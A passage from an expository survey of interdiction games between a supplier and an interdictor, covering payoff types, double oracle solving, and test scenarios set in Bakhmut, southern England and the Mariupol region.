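The example assumes that the interdictor can always get to the road it picks. In a layered graph, whether it can depends on where it starts. If it were three steps away from every point on the short roads, a convoy could finish its trip before the interdictor arrived. The supplier would then take a short road every time and, at γ = 0.9, score 0.81. With moving interdictors, how useful an exit is depends on its distance from the interdictor as well as from the supplier.

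### When the first interception ends the run

In the logistical interdiction game, the first interception ends the run, so a second would make no difference. Černý and colleagues call this a binary payoff. They contrast it with a linear payoff, which adds a penalty for every interception, as when a driver gets several speeding fines on one trip.

In their example of the difference, a route has two stages, each with an upper and a lower road. The supplier can switch roads between stages, but the interdictor must stay on the upper or lower side throughout, and it chooses each side half the time.

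| Supplier's route | Average number of interceptions | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, then upper | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lower, then lower | 1 | 1/2 |
| Upper, then lower | 1 | 0 |
| Lower, then upper | 1 | 0 |

A supplier that stays on one side meets the interdictor twice or not at all, while one that switches always meets it once. If the payoff counts interceptions, all four routes are equally good. If the first interception ends the run, the supplier should pick a side at random and stay on it. Choosing at random again before the second stage would get the supplier through only a quarter of the time. The product formula in *MLN-EIGS* gives each of the four routes a chance of 1/4, so it does not distinguish the two that stay on one side from the two that switch and always fail.

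The supplier's best move at the second stage depends on how it got there. If it has survived the upper road, the interdictor must be on the lower side, and the supplier should stay where it is. The supplier cannot follow this plan if it chooses by fixed probabilities at each junction, regardless of its earlier route. Černý and colleagues point out that a machine-learning program given only its current position could therefore fail to find the equilibrium.

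With linear payoffs, the odds at each junction are enough, and the game is much easier to solve. Vaněk described the same trade-off in 2011, noting that a payoff that adds up shared nodes allows fast calculation but an exact one does not. He also reported that the approximate payoff can lead to unlimited error in placing defenders who stay in one place. An interdictor can destroy a supply convoy only once, so the binary payoff is the natural choice despite the extra computation.

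### Neither side can react

Each side in the logistical interdiction game chooses its whole path before setting out. Along the way, the interdictor learns nothing about the convoy's position, and the supplier learns only that it has not been caught yet.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Interdiction of Urban Criminals with the Aid of Real-Time Information*, show how much this assumption can matter. In a small example, a fugitive heads for one of two exits, and a single police team starts between them. If the team cannot see the fugitive, it must guess the exit and succeeds half the time, but if it can track the fugitive, it waits for the fugitive's first turn, drives to the matching exit and always makes the capture. They prove that in other networks the proportional loss from ignoring such information can be arbitrarily large.

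Outside the model, tracking does not guarantee a capture. In a cited study of police pursuits, officers who received a vehicle's position every few seconds from a GPS tag caught the driver in 61 per cent of urban cases.

In later pursuit games, the modeller chooses what each side can see. Zhuang and colleagues' software can let either side, both or neither see the other's position. It also allows roads to take different times to cross, and existing learning methods did worse on maps with such roads than on maps where every road took one step. In the game that Kumar and colleagues study, both sides see every position and choose again at each step.

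A supply convoy that an interdictor can watch from the air is closer to these pursuit games than to the logistical interdiction game.

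## Solving the delivery game, and the Bakhmut test

A layered graph has finitely many paths, so in principle an analyst could solve the delivery game like the game of two roads. The table would have a row for each of the supplier's paths and a column for each of the interdictor's, and a linear program would find the best odds. In the earlier example of 25 places and ten steps, each side has nearly ten million paths, so the table would need about 10¹⁴ entries. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), who present *GUARD*, a framework for building test games from public data, report that lists of patrol paths "explode in size" when a game has many time steps. A solver may be able to do without the lists, depending on how the payoff treats a second interception.

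### When every interception counts

If the supplier incurs a penalty for each interception, neither side needs a list of paths. Černý and colleagues describe each side's strategy as a flow, much as Washburn and Wood did for a supplier facing a fixed inspection point. Let f(a) be the probability that the supplier's path uses arc a, and h(d) the probability that the interdictor's path uses arc d. In the example with 25 places, the flows require about 1,250 numbers instead of a probability for each of ten million paths.

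The average number of interceptions depends only on these flows. It is

Σ R(d,a)·h(d)·f(a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of arcs, and R(d,a) is 1 if an interdictor on arc d intercepts a supplier on arc a and 0 otherwise. Each term is the probability of one particular interception, because the two sides choose independently. Several interceptions may fall on the same trip, but that doesn't change the average.

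A single linear program then finds the interdictor's best flow. It gives each node i a number w(i), the average number of interceptions that still await a supplier who continues from i by the safest route:

maximise w(start)

subject to w(i) ≤ w(j) + Σ R(d,a)·h(d) for every supplier arc a from i to j,

where the sum runs over the interdictor's arcs d, w is 0 in the last layer, and h is a flow. (The published version, which uses payoffs instead of interceptions, swaps the two node values in this constraint, apparently by mistake.) The program resembles Israeli and Wood's program for delays, with expected interceptions in place of travel times.

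In the two-stage route from the previous section, the interdictor must stay on the upper or lower side throughout. If it chooses the upper side with probability q, the supplier meets q interceptions on average on each upper road and 1 − q on each lower road. The supplier takes the road with the lower average at both stages, so w(start) is twice the smaller of q and 1 − q. This is largest at q = 1/2, where the supplier meets one interception per trip on average.

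The number of variables and constraints grows with the number of arcs in the layered graph rather than the number of paths, so a computer can solve the game in polynomial time. To carry out a flow, a side picks its next arc at random at each node, with probabilities proportional to the flow on the outgoing arcs, regardless of how it reached the node.

### When survival is evidence

Flows no longer determine the payoff if the first interception ends the run. On the two-stage route, a supplier that picks a side and stays on it has the same flow as one that picks again at the second stage, yet gets through twice as often.

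A supplier that survives a stage learns something about where the interdictor is, and ignoring that information does more harm as the number of stages grows. Suppose that each stage has three roads, and the interdictor picks one at random and guards it at every stage. A supplier that survives the first stage knows that its own road is safe, and the probability that the interdictor is on each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the supplier stays on its road, it gets through two thirds of the time, however many stages there are. If it instead picks a road at random at each stage, it completes 4/9 of its runs over two stages and fewer than 2 per cent over ten.

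Černý and colleagues prove that some of these games have no equilibrium in which the odds at each node are independent of the earlier route. They conjecture that such an equilibrium does exist in the special case where both sides have the same arcs, every safe arrival is worth the same, and an interception requires both sides to use the same arc at the same time. Their experiments support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. Even if true, it would not cover logistical interdiction, where late deliveries are worth less and only the supplier can enter the end nodes.

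### What makes it hard

With this payoff, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. The proof, adapted from the one Zhang and colleagues gave for the escape game, turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". In the game, the interdictor's path sets each variable to true or false in turn, while the supplier's path picks one condition. The interdictor catches the supplier if the variable settings satisfy that condition. The value of the game is therefore zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so solving the game also solves the puzzle.

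Finding a best response is also NP-hard for either side, even when the opponent mixes among only a limited number of known paths. Just checking a proposed equilibrium may therefore be difficult, because it requires ruling out a better response for each side. But Černý and colleagues found that commercial software could often compute best responses in practice, at least when the opponent used few paths.

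### Growing a small game

The double oracle method exploits this. It needs only a best response at each step, and it never lists the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, credit it to a 2003 paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum. In the delivery game it works as follows:

1. Give each side a short list of paths.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only the paths on its list.
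3. Search the whole layered graph for each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium strategy.
4. Add these responses to the lists and return to step 2, unless they improve on the small game by too little to matter.

The stopping test uses the equilibrium gap, which is the payoff when the supplier plays its best response minus the payoff when the interdictor plays its best response. The value of the game always lies between those two payoffs. The gap is also the sum of what the two sides could gain by switching strategies, so if it is at most ε, neither side can gain more than ε.

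The three roads from the previous section illustrate the method. At a delay factor of 0.9, a safe trip is worth 0.81 on short roads A and B and 0.656 on long road C. Both lists initially contain only road A.

| Round | Supplier's list | Interdictor's list | Payoff if supplier responds best | Payoff if interdictor responds best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.81 (takes B) | 0 | 0.81 |
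| 2 | A, B | A | 0.81 | 0 (guards B) | 0.81 |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.656 (takes C) | 0.405 | 0.251 |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B | 0.656 | 0 (guards C) | 0.656 |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gap grows between rounds 3 and 4 because the supplier has found a road that the interdictor does not yet have on its list. A small improvement in one round therefore doesn't mean the method is nearly finished. In larger tests by Černý and colleagues, the gap often dropped suddenly near the end.

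This example is too small for the method to save any work at a delay factor of 0.9, because both lists end up with every road. At 0.5, the long road is not worth taking even when unguarded, so the method stops after round 3 without either side adding it. The hope is that nearly all paths on a real map can be left out in the same way.

### Best responses by integer program

Suppose the supplier's current strategy takes each listed path p with probability x(p), and a safe trip on p is worth r(p). The interdictor's best response solves an integer program with a variable for each of its arcs, which is 1 if its path uses the arc and 0 if not. The flow conditions force the chosen arcs to form a single path. The program is then to

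maximise Σ x(p)·r(p)·y(p)

subject to y(p) ≤ the number of chosen arcs that intercept p, and 0 ≤ y(p) ≤ 1.

Because y(p) cannot exceed 1, intercepting the same convoy a second time adds nothing. Suppose the supplier takes three equally valuable paths with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. One patrol would meet the first path twice, and another would meet the second and third once each. If every interception counted, the first patrol would be better, averaging 0.8 interceptions against 0.6. But it stops only 40 per cent of convoys, while the second stops 60 per cent.

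The supplier's program similarly chooses a path and an end node, and multiplies that node's value by the total probability of the interdictor paths that would miss the convoy. Each program grows with the opponent's list, so later rounds take longer.

Černý and colleagues tried several ways to speed this up. The only one that helped consistently was to stop the solver after one second and add the best path found so far. This works because the solver usually finds a good path quickly and spends most of its time proving that no other path is better. But a suboptimal path makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the method could stop too early. To prevent this, they solve the programs exactly every 20 rounds and allow more time whenever the gap looks very small. On a map of Lower Manhattan, the shortcut made the method up to about three times faster.

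They also tried deleting any path that no small-game equilibrium had used for 50 rounds, but they could delete almost none. After the first 50 or so, most paths kept returning in different combinations. The supplier may need a path when the patrols change, even if it looked useless before.

In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues use the same method, but the interdictor attacks roads rather than driving along them, and the supplier has a simpler task because its best response is an ordinary shortest path. Samanta and colleagues also reduce their fugitive's problem to a shortest path, but only by assuming that interceptions are independent. For the police, they replace the integer program with a greedy rule. They give each of the fugitive's listed paths a colour, and a patrol repeatedly drives to the nearest place with a colour it has not yet touched. They prove that even deciding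 whether one patrol of limited length can touch every colour is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The greedy rule is fast, but it treats all listed paths as equally likely. If a fugitive takes one path 90 per cent of the time and two others 5 per cent each, a patrol that touches the two rare paths covers two colours out of three but catches the fugitive only 10 per cent of the time. The rule is also not guaranteed to find a patrol close to the best one. A better patrol may still exist when the rule finds nothing new, so the end of the search does not prove that the strategies are near equilibrium.

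### How many rounds

With exact best responses, the double oracle method must finish, because each round adds at least one new path and the graph has finitely many. Zhang and Sandholm report that it typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list, but their results also show that it can need far more.

In one of their games, two players each name a number. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed, so each side's support is a single plan. But the best response to a list of numbers is never more than one above the highest on the list, so the method has to climb one number at a time. With about a million numbers and a random start, it takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

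Other games have no small equilibrium. If one player picks a string of 20 zeros and ones and the other tries to guess it, the first player must use all of the roughly one million strings equally often. Here the method at least finds an approximate equilibrium fairly quickly.

Neither game looks much like a road map, and the evidence from maps is more encouraging. Plots by Černý and colleagues show the method finishing within a few hundred rounds in pursuit and anti-terrorism games on a small grid and in Lower Manhattan. The final supports were at most two to five times smaller than the lists, so the method had added few unnecessary paths.

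Krever and colleagues compared anti-poaching games, built from the recorded movements of elephants in Cameroon, with games of the same size and random payoffs. In the zero-sum versions written out as full tables, the equilibria of the realistic games used only about 40 to 60 per cent as many plans as those of the random games, and the double oracle method typically converged faster on the realistic games. In a non-zero-sum game about protecting infrastructure in New York, however, the defender mixed more plans with realistic data (14) than with random data (one or two).

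### The grid tests

Černý and colleagues first tested logistical interdiction on a grid of 25 places. The supplier starts in a bottom corner, the interdictor starts in the centre, and the two top corners are exits. Each of the supplier's arcs is missing with a probability of 0.1, while the interdictor can use the whole grid. They solved 20 instances of every setting with random elements, with a limit of six hours per instance.

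A linear program over the full list of paths could not solve even the smallest logistical cases. These had around 100,000 paths in all, and if each side had half of them, the payoff table would have 2.5 billion entries. The double oracle method solved games with up to about 10²³ paths in roughly 10 to 100 seconds.

On the grid, the delay factor had a strong effect. When it is low, the supplier uses a simple strategy, rushing to an exit and accepting more risk of capture. As it approaches 1, safety matters more than speed, and the supplier mixes more paths. Above 1, in the persistent threat games, the lists, supports and run times all rose, with run times rising steeply, because a raider that wants to stay as long as possible has to remain unpredictable the whole time.

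### Bakhmut

The larger test uses a road map with 721 nodes and 1,229 arcs of Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine. The starting positions follow the front line as it stood on 2 March 2023. The Ukrainian supplier chooses between two entry points in the west and tries to reach any of three equally valuable exits at the front. The Russian interdictor chooses among its own starting points and can use the same roads.

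Černý and colleagues took the roads from OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. They merged junctions within about 30 metres of each other, which makes the game smaller and lets an interdictor catch a convoy from close by. They then divided the roads into sections of about 200 metres, each taking one time step to cross, and allowed both sides to wait anywhere.

The horizons ranged from about 40 to 160 steps, and the number of paths from about 10²⁶ to 10¹⁰⁶, but the layered graph had at most about 1.5 million arcs. According to the plots, the double oracle method took roughly 15 minutes to an hour. This is good evidence that it can handle a real road network of this size, but weaker evidence about other towns, because the test used one map and one set of starting positions.

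In the Bakhmut test, Černý and colleagues compare run times and the sizes of strategies. They do not use records of actual supply runs or losses, and they chose the interdictor's speed and its rule for catching a convoy rather than estimating them from events in the city. The test is therefore no evidence that the strategies would have saved any convoys.

Lengthening the horizon barely changed the run time at first, and later increased it only slightly. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths by four or five, but most of the new paths only add waiting or detours, which a supplier in a hurry avoids. The two sides also start far apart, so their choices hardly matter until both have driven to the front.

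An earlier experiment shows even more clearly that the number of paths is a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. The game was between rangers and poachers on a map of Minnewaska State Park in New York. In one instance, adding a 21st step made the game faster to solve because it let the poacher reach a spot beside a rich animal habitat. The poacher then went there almost every time, which made the equilibrium simpler. A supply game could also become faster to solve if a longer horizon brought a much more valuable exit within reach.

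In Bakhmut, raising the delay factor from 0.9 to 0.99 made the strategies more complex, and did so more noticeably than raising the horizon from 85 to 110 steps. The higher delay factor also tended to lengthen the run time, especially in the smaller games, but less than on the grid.

Since each step is 200 metres, a cargo loses half its value about every 1.3 kilometres at a delay factor of 0.9, and about every 14 kilometres at 0.99. A truck averaging 30 kilometres an hour would cover those distances in less than three minutes and about 28 minutes, respectively. The faster loss seems far too steep for food or ammunition, so the more complex strategies at 0.99 are probably the better guide to what a supplier would need.

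A low delay factor also complicates the stopping test. At 0.9, a delivery after 70 steps is worth about 0.0006, less than the tolerance of 0.001 that Černý and colleagues set for the gap. If no delivery could arrive sooner, any pair of strategies would pass. Černý and colleagues rescale the payoffs to a range of 0 to 10, but this solves the problem only if the deliveries the supplier can make are worth much more than 0.001 on the new scale.

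## Cargo, warehouses and several kinds of transport, 2024

The convoy in the Bakhmut test makes one run with one load, and its payoff depends only on when it arrives. Supplying an army usually takes several vehicles that depend on each other. A train may bring shells to a depot for trucks to carry to the front, where the shells are useless until the guns arrive. *Contested Logistics*, which Černý and colleagues presented at the 2024 GameSec conference, models this kind of operation as a game.

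*A Stochastic Program for Optimizing Military Sealift Subject to Attack* (Morton, Salmerón and Wood, 2002) had already modelled cargo that changes vehicles. It presents an early version of the 2009 sealift model, in which cargo travels by ship to ports near a war and then inland, but the attacks are random rather than chosen by an opponent.

### Vehicles and warehouses

Some places in the network have a warehouse. A warehouse may start with a stock of goods, need goods, or just be a place where one vehicle leaves a load for another. Each vehicle has its own starting place, speed, and limits on weight and volume. It also has its own arcs, since trains need railways and planes fly straight between airports. Every vehicle therefore gets its own layered graph.

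The supplier's plan is a set of paths, one for each vehicle, and the supplier chooses them together. If each of four vehicles had a thousand possible paths, there would be a trillion plans.

The interdictor chooses a set of arcs within its budget, and those arcs stay closed for the whole game. A vehicle therefore cannot get past a strike by waiting, unlike a convoy in the Bakhmut test, which can wait for a patrol to leave. Time still matters because a truck cannot collect goods until the train has dropped them off, and everything has to reach its destination by the end of the time horizon. The game has no delay factor, so a delivery in the first hour counts as much as one in the last.

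### Routes first, loads later

The supplier decides in two stages. It first fixes all the routes in secret, at the same time as the interdictor chooses its strikes. After seeing the strikes, it decides what each vehicle will carry, but it can no longer change the routes. A vehicle that tries to cross a struck arc is lost with everything on board. Before it reaches that arc, the vehicle can still carry goods, for instance to a warehouse where another vehicle picks them up.

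Suppose a depot holds 10 units of fuel, and two trucks that can each carry 10 units leave for the front by different roads. The interdictor can strike one road. If the supplier had to load the trucks without knowing which, it could put half the fuel on each and be sure of only 5 units arriving. In the two-stage game, it knows which road will be struck, so it puts all the fuel on the other truck and all 10 units arrive. This advantage depends on spare capacity. If the depot held 20 units, both trucks would be full, and only 10 units would arrive whether or not the supplier knew about the strike.

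The two-stage idea comes from Bertsimas and colleagues, whose supplier ships in bulk and so does not need to randomise. In this model, the supplier can divide the cargo freely but must still randomise its routes, because a train can only be on one line at a time.

In the model, the supplier knows about every strike before it loads anything but cannot turn a vehicle back, so an empty train may drive onto a bridge that the supplier knows is down. A real dispatcher would probably stop the train, but would also learn of some strikes only after the loaded vehicles had left. The supplier in the model therefore has too little control over its vehicles and too much information about the strikes. Because it loads with full knowledge of the strikes, it never has to lose any cargo. The model counts the loss of a vehicle only as the loss of the deliveries it would have made.

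### Counting complete kits

The payoff depends on complete sets of goods. Let s(w,p) be the amount of item p at place w when the game ends, and D(w,p) the amount that the place needs. The place scores according to the item that is scarcest relative to need:

payoff = Σ P(w)·min{U(w), the smallest s(w,p)/D(w,p)},

where the sum runs over the places, the smallest ratio is taken over the items that the place needs, P(w) is the worth of one complete set there, and U(w) is the largest number of sets that count. Economists call this a Leontief payoff.

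The paper has "max" where this formula has "min". That must be a slip, because with "max" a place that received nothing would score as if it had received U(w) sets. Černý and colleagues cap the score at U(w) in the programs they use to solve the game, and their hardness proof also relies on this cap.

If a place needs 3 units of A and 2 of B, and it gets 3 of A and 1 of B, it has half a set. More of A would add nothing, but one more unit of B would double the score. An interdictor can therefore make a large delivery of A worthless by stopping a small delivery of B. Measuring total tonnage, as Harris and Ross did, implies that any item can replace any other, whereas the Leontief payoff allows no substitution. Most real supplies fall between the two, since a soldier with boots and a rifle but no helmet is still useful to an army.

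### Why both best responses are hard

The double oracle method, which solved the Bakhmut game, also works here. But it requires finding a best response for each side, and Černý and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-hard.

The supplier's program starts from a list of strike plans with known probabilities. It chooses one path for each vehicle and a separate set of loads for each strike plan, because the supplier loads the vehicles after learning which strikes happened. Its objective is the average payoff. Constraints prevent goods from arriving over a struck arc and prevent a lost vehicle from carrying anything later on its path. The program grows from round to round because each strike plan added to the list needs its own set of loads.

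This problem is hard even when the interdictor can do no harm, because it is hard to arrange for the vehicles to meet. The proof again uses the logic puzzle of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. One vehicle passes through the variables in turn and must stop at either a "true" or a "false" warehouse for each. Every condition has a small truck carrying one package, which it can leave at any warehouse whose setting satisfies the condition. The first vehicle can collect all the packages exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

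Planners face the same difficulty when they don't model an enemy. Dahan (2025) describes a planning method for a mixed military fleet. In a case study with the US Marine Corps, the method met twice as much demand as benchmark methods and took nearly 30 per cent less time.

The interdictor's program has to account for how the supplier will reload after any set of strikes. Like Royset and Wood's program for flows, it is built by adding a penalty for using struck arcs and then taking the dual of the supplier's problem. Here the penalty applies to whatever a vehicle carries on a struck arc and on the rest of its path.

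This search is hard even against one vehicle with one package. Suppose the supplier mixes among many routes, and each bridge lies on several of them. To find out whether five strikes can block every route, the interdictor has to solve set cover, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a few overlapping sets can cover a whole collection.

Černý and colleagues measured run times on square grids of 25 to 49 places, with two trucks starting at opposite corners. The other two corners each needed 3 units of A and 2 of B. One truck started beside 4 units of A and 1 of B, and the other beside 1 of A and 3 of B, so neither could fill a whole order from its own corner. A central warehouse held one unit of each. The method usually stopped the supplier's program after five seconds and used the best plan found by then.

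For horizons of 6 to 16 steps, average run times are plotted on a scale from about ten seconds to nearly three hours. Games with a budget of 1 were clearly the easiest, and those with higher budgets were about equally hard. When striking any arc uses one unit of the budget, a budget of 4 makes the game trivial, because four strikes can close both arcs into each corner that needs goods.

### Southern England

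The larger of the two illustrative scenarios has more cargo than the other, but not a more detailed map. It covers southern England, divided into provinces taken from a computer game about the Second World War. The goods are boots, rifles and helmets, and equipping one soldier takes one of each. Two provinces hold 20 of each item, and two others have unlimited demand. The supplier has two trains, which carry 20 items each and need railways, and two trucks, which carry 5 each and can drive between any neighbouring provinces. The interdiction game lasts ten steps, and the interdictor can strike two arcs.

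A full train can equip 6⅔ soldiers, since the model allows fractions of a soldier. Without an interdictor, the supplier could equip 31.7 soldiers. The value of the game is 9.259 soldiers, or about 1.4 trainloads.

At equilibrium the supplier mixes four plans, with probabilities of 4/9, 1/9, 5/21 and 13/63. They differ mainly in what Train 1 does. It starts at a supply province close to both places that need goods. In the last two plans (combined probability 4/9), it delivers directly along a western line. In the first plan it goes east and drops its cargo partway, and the trucks carry it the rest of the way. In the second it leaves one load in the east for the trucks, then returns for another and takes that one west. This exposes the train to strikes on both lines, but if the strike is in the west, the first load has already arrived.

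The trucks also avoid the trains' routes. In the first plan, one truck collects goods from the same supply province and takes a long detour to its destination, because the shorter route would share an arc with Train 1 and a single strike there would stop both vehicles.

### Declining a certain hit

Train 2 is completely predictable. In all four plans it travels to the distant supply province, loads, and delivers to the same place, so one strike anywhere on this route is certain to stop it. Yet in one of the interdictor's four plans, which has a probability of 7/18, both strikes go elsewhere. They close the western and eastern ways out of Train 1's supply province. (The paper later gives the second struck arc as a different one in the west, but only the eastern one would close both ways out.)

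The interdictor has only two strikes, so using one on a certain hit means giving up what that strike could have done elsewhere. Suppose a slow train brings 7 kits by a known route, and a fast train brings 20 by one of two lines, chosen with equal probability. If the interdictor hits the slow train and guesses the fast train's line, 10 kits arrive on average. If it closes both lines and lets the slow train through, only 7 arrive. If the fast train brought only 12 kits, the first plan would let through 6 on average, so hitting the slow train would be the better choice.

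Černý and colleagues call this choice surprising and attribute it to distance. Train 2 needs a long trip to deliver one load, while Train 1 can deliver far more in the same time. The interdictor loses nothing by this choice, because at equilibrium every plan it uses holds the supplier to the same average of 9.259. The supplier may lose little by leaving Train 2 predictable, because a strike on that train cannot also hit Train 1.

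### The Mariupol region

The other scenario takes its setting from a Ukrainian attack in January 2024 on a railway bridge that linked occupied Mariupol with Russia. Russia is the supplier and Ukraine is the interdictor. The network's 17 nodes are railway stations in an area that includes Mariupol, Donetsk, Taganrog and Rostov-on-Don. The data on roads, railways and airports come from OpenStreetMap. The supplier has five one-hour steps and one train, one truck and one plane, each of which can carry all the available cargo.

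Only the map is realistic; Černý and colleagues describe the logistics settings as hypothetical. The train averages 200 kilometres an hour, the truck averages 100, and loading takes no time.

The stocks, spread over six places in the south-east, total 21 units of A and 17 of B. Mariupol needs 11 of A and 13 of B, and a complete delivery there is worth 1.3. Donetsk needs 14 of A and 11 of B, and a complete delivery there is worth 1.1. Each unit of B can add at most 0.1 in either city, so no plan can score more than 1.7. With no interdictor, the best plan scores 1.5956. In that plan, the plane takes goods partway to Donetsk, where the train picks them up. Meanwhile, the truck gathers goods in the east and brings them to Rostov-on-Don, and the plane flies them to Mariupol.

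Every delivery in this plan depends on one of two final legs, so an interdictor who knows the plan can reduce the score to zero with two strikes. When the interdictor has two strikes, the supplier averages 1.0401 at equilibrium, which is 65 per cent of the best score without an interdictor. The paper lists five plans for the supplier, with probabilities of 0.339, 0.337, 0.093, 0.076 and 0.062. These add up to only 0.91, so the list either omits some rarer plans or contains an error. The truck follows its original route only in the least likely of the five. More often it drives straight to Donetsk or Mariupol, without using the plane.

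The interdictor also mixes five plans, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.462. The interdictor consistently attacks the train, which has the fewest available routes. It also often attacks the link between the region's main cities, and sometimes one of the plane's routes.

### Planning for the wrong budget

In all these strategies, the supplier is assumed to know how many strikes to expect. Černý and colleagues tested how the strategies perform when the supplier expects the wrong number. In the tables below, each row is a strategy computed for one expected strike budget, and each column gives the average payoff for one actual budget.

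Southern England:

| Supplier plans for | No strikes | 1 strike | 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No strikes** | 31.7 | 8.33 | 0 |
| **1 strike** | 25.8 | 16.7 | 6.67 |
| **2 strikes** | 23.3 | 15.9 | 9.26 |

The Mariupol region:

| Supplier plans for | No strikes | 1 strike | 2 strikes | 3 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No strikes** | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 strike** | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
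| **2 strikes** | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| **3 strikes** | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The correct guess is always best in its column, because an equilibrium strategy is by definition the best one against the strongest reply within that budget. The tables also show how much a supplier loses by guessing wrong. Černý and colleagues call the loss from preparing for strikes that never come the price of robustness. In England, a supplier that prepares for two strikes and meets none equips 23.3 soldiers instead of 31.7, so the price is about a quarter of what it could have delivered. They consider this relatively low and conclude that "it is better to be safe than sorry".

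In the tables, underestimating the attacker's budget by one strike reduces the payoff more than overestimating it by one. Overestimating reduces the payoff by at most 19 per cent in England and 7 per cent around Mariupol, while underestimating reduces it by at least 28 per cent in England and 25 per cent around Mariupol. A supplier that expects no strikes and suffers one loses half its deliveries in England and two thirds around Mariupol.

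But these percentages compare losses from different starting points, and the losses in soldiers equipped are almost the same. In England, a supplier that prepares for two strikes and meets none equips 8.4 fewer soldiers than it could have, while one that prepares for none and meets two equips 9.26 fewer. If the supplier believes there will be either two strikes or none, and cares only about average deliveries, it should prepare for two strikes only if it puts their chance at nearly one in two or higher. An army that would collapse if nothing arrived should still choose the cautious plan because of the consequences of total failure, which the model's payoff does not include.

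The case for planning for a strike is stronger around Mariupol. If no strike comes, the plan for one strike delivers as much as the best plan for an undisturbed run, at least to two decimal places, and if one does come, it delivers three times as much.

The claim also cannot hold for every overestimate. If a planner assumes the interdictor has enough strikes to cut off every destination, the value of the game is zero and every strategy is optimal, including sending no trucks. If the real budget is smaller, the supplier may then deliver nothing when some cargo could have got through. The tables stop at budgets of 2 and 3. In the Mariupol region, three strikes are far too few to cut off every destination, and the supplier can still average 0.89 against them.

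Later tests with single vehicles were less favourable. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues report cases where planning for too strong an interdictor reduced a vehicle's chance of survival by about a third. Their strategies minimise a different payoff, however, so part of that loss may come from the choice of measure.

A supplier unsure of the budget could also include that uncertainty in the game instead of assuming one number. Dahan studies such a game, in which an inspector divides detection equipment among places such as seaports and a smuggler tries to get goods past it. Neither side knows exactly what resources the other has.

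### Routes that only avoid each other

A planner could spread the traffic out without solving the game. Černý and colleagues tested one such rule, the min-overlap heuristic. It picks a fixed number of plans so that the busiest arc carries as few vehicles as possible across all of them. Each plan must deliver a required minimum when there is no interdictor. The supplier then uses each plan equally often.

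The 15 versions tested for England used three to seven plans, and the 20 for the Mariupol region used five to 25. Against an interdictor that knew the probabilities and attacked where it would do the most damage, the best version for England equipped 4.29 soldiers, less than half the equilibrium average, and the worst equipped 1.11. Scores for the Mariupol region ranged from 0.344 to 0.730, or 33 to 70 per cent of the value of the game. Adding plans did not reliably improve the score. With a required minimum of 1.2, going from five plans to ten reduced it from 0.720 to 0.410.

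The game of two roads and one block shows one reason for this. The roads do not overlap, so the rule would send the convoy down each road half the time. The interdictor would then block the good road every time, and the average delivery would be 1/2 of a unit instead of the 3/4 that the supplier can guarantee. The rule is based on the number of vehicles on an arc, not on what the supplier would lose if they were stopped. Train 2 would also go against the rule, because it takes the same route in every plan of the England equilibrium.

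This is a fair warning against one plausible shortcut. It is less informative about experienced planners, who would at least give the more valuable routes extra thought. The paper does not compare its strategies with theirs.

### The limits of a coarse map

The Mariupol network has 17 nodes for an area that spans four cities, too few to show which road a driver should take out of town. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type may become too large to solve if they include both the delivery plan and detailed routes. They propose using a coarse game, or some other planning method, to decide which vehicle takes what to where, and then a separate game on a detailed map to choose the route for each run.

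Splitting the problem into separate games makes larger problems manageable but loses some of the coordination of the joint game. The truck in England takes its long detour only because the short route would share an arc with Train 1. A planner who solved the truck's route separately would see no reason to avoid that arc and would have to add the restriction by hand. Each separate game also needs its own interdiction budget. If every game is given the interdictor's full budget, the supplier prepares for more strikes in total than the interdictor can make.

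## Single-vehicle routes on full road maps, 2025

In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues reduce the problem to a single run by one vehicle from a start node to a release node. A planner chooses the route while an interdictor simultaneously chooses a set of arcs to strike within its budget. The vehicle has no cargo to load and no other vehicle to meet, so the model omits the warehouses and complete kits of *Contested Logistics*. It also omits the moving patrols of *Layered Graph Security Games*. Strikes last for the whole run, as in *Contested Logistics*, but with only one vehicle the model doesn't need a separate copy of the map for each time step.

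The single-vehicle model can be solved quickly on full road maps. The largest map has 56,410 nodes and takes less than a minute and a half to solve. By comparison, the cargo game around Mariupol had 17 nodes, and the Bakhmut game had 721 and took up to about an hour. Černý and colleagues developed the model with the US Office of Naval Research, mainly for planners who route individual vehicles and need a new route quickly when they lose a bridge or a threat appears. They want it to run on handheld devices without commercial optimisation software.

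### The cost of a run

Each arc e has a travel cost T(e), in time or distance, and a penalty P(e) that the vehicle incurs if the interdictor has struck the arc. Let f(e) be 1 if the vehicle uses arc e, and y(e) be 1 if the interdictor strikes it. The cost of the run is

Σ [T(e)·f(e) + P(e)·f(e)·y(e)],

where the sum runs over all arcs. The supplier wants this cost as low as possible and the interdictor wants it as high as possible. A vehicle that crosses three struck arcs incurs three penalties, as if it were certain to survive the first two. The formula also puts delay and danger on one scale, so a planner has to decide how many minutes a strike is worth.

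Suppose two roads lead from the start to the release node. The north road has a travel cost of 4 and crosses a bridge, which makes its penalty 3. The south road has a travel cost of 5 and a penalty of 1. The interdictor can strike one road. The table gives the supplier's cost.

| | Interdictor strikes north | Interdictor strikes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier takes north** | 7 | 4 |
| **Supplier takes south** | 5 | 6 |

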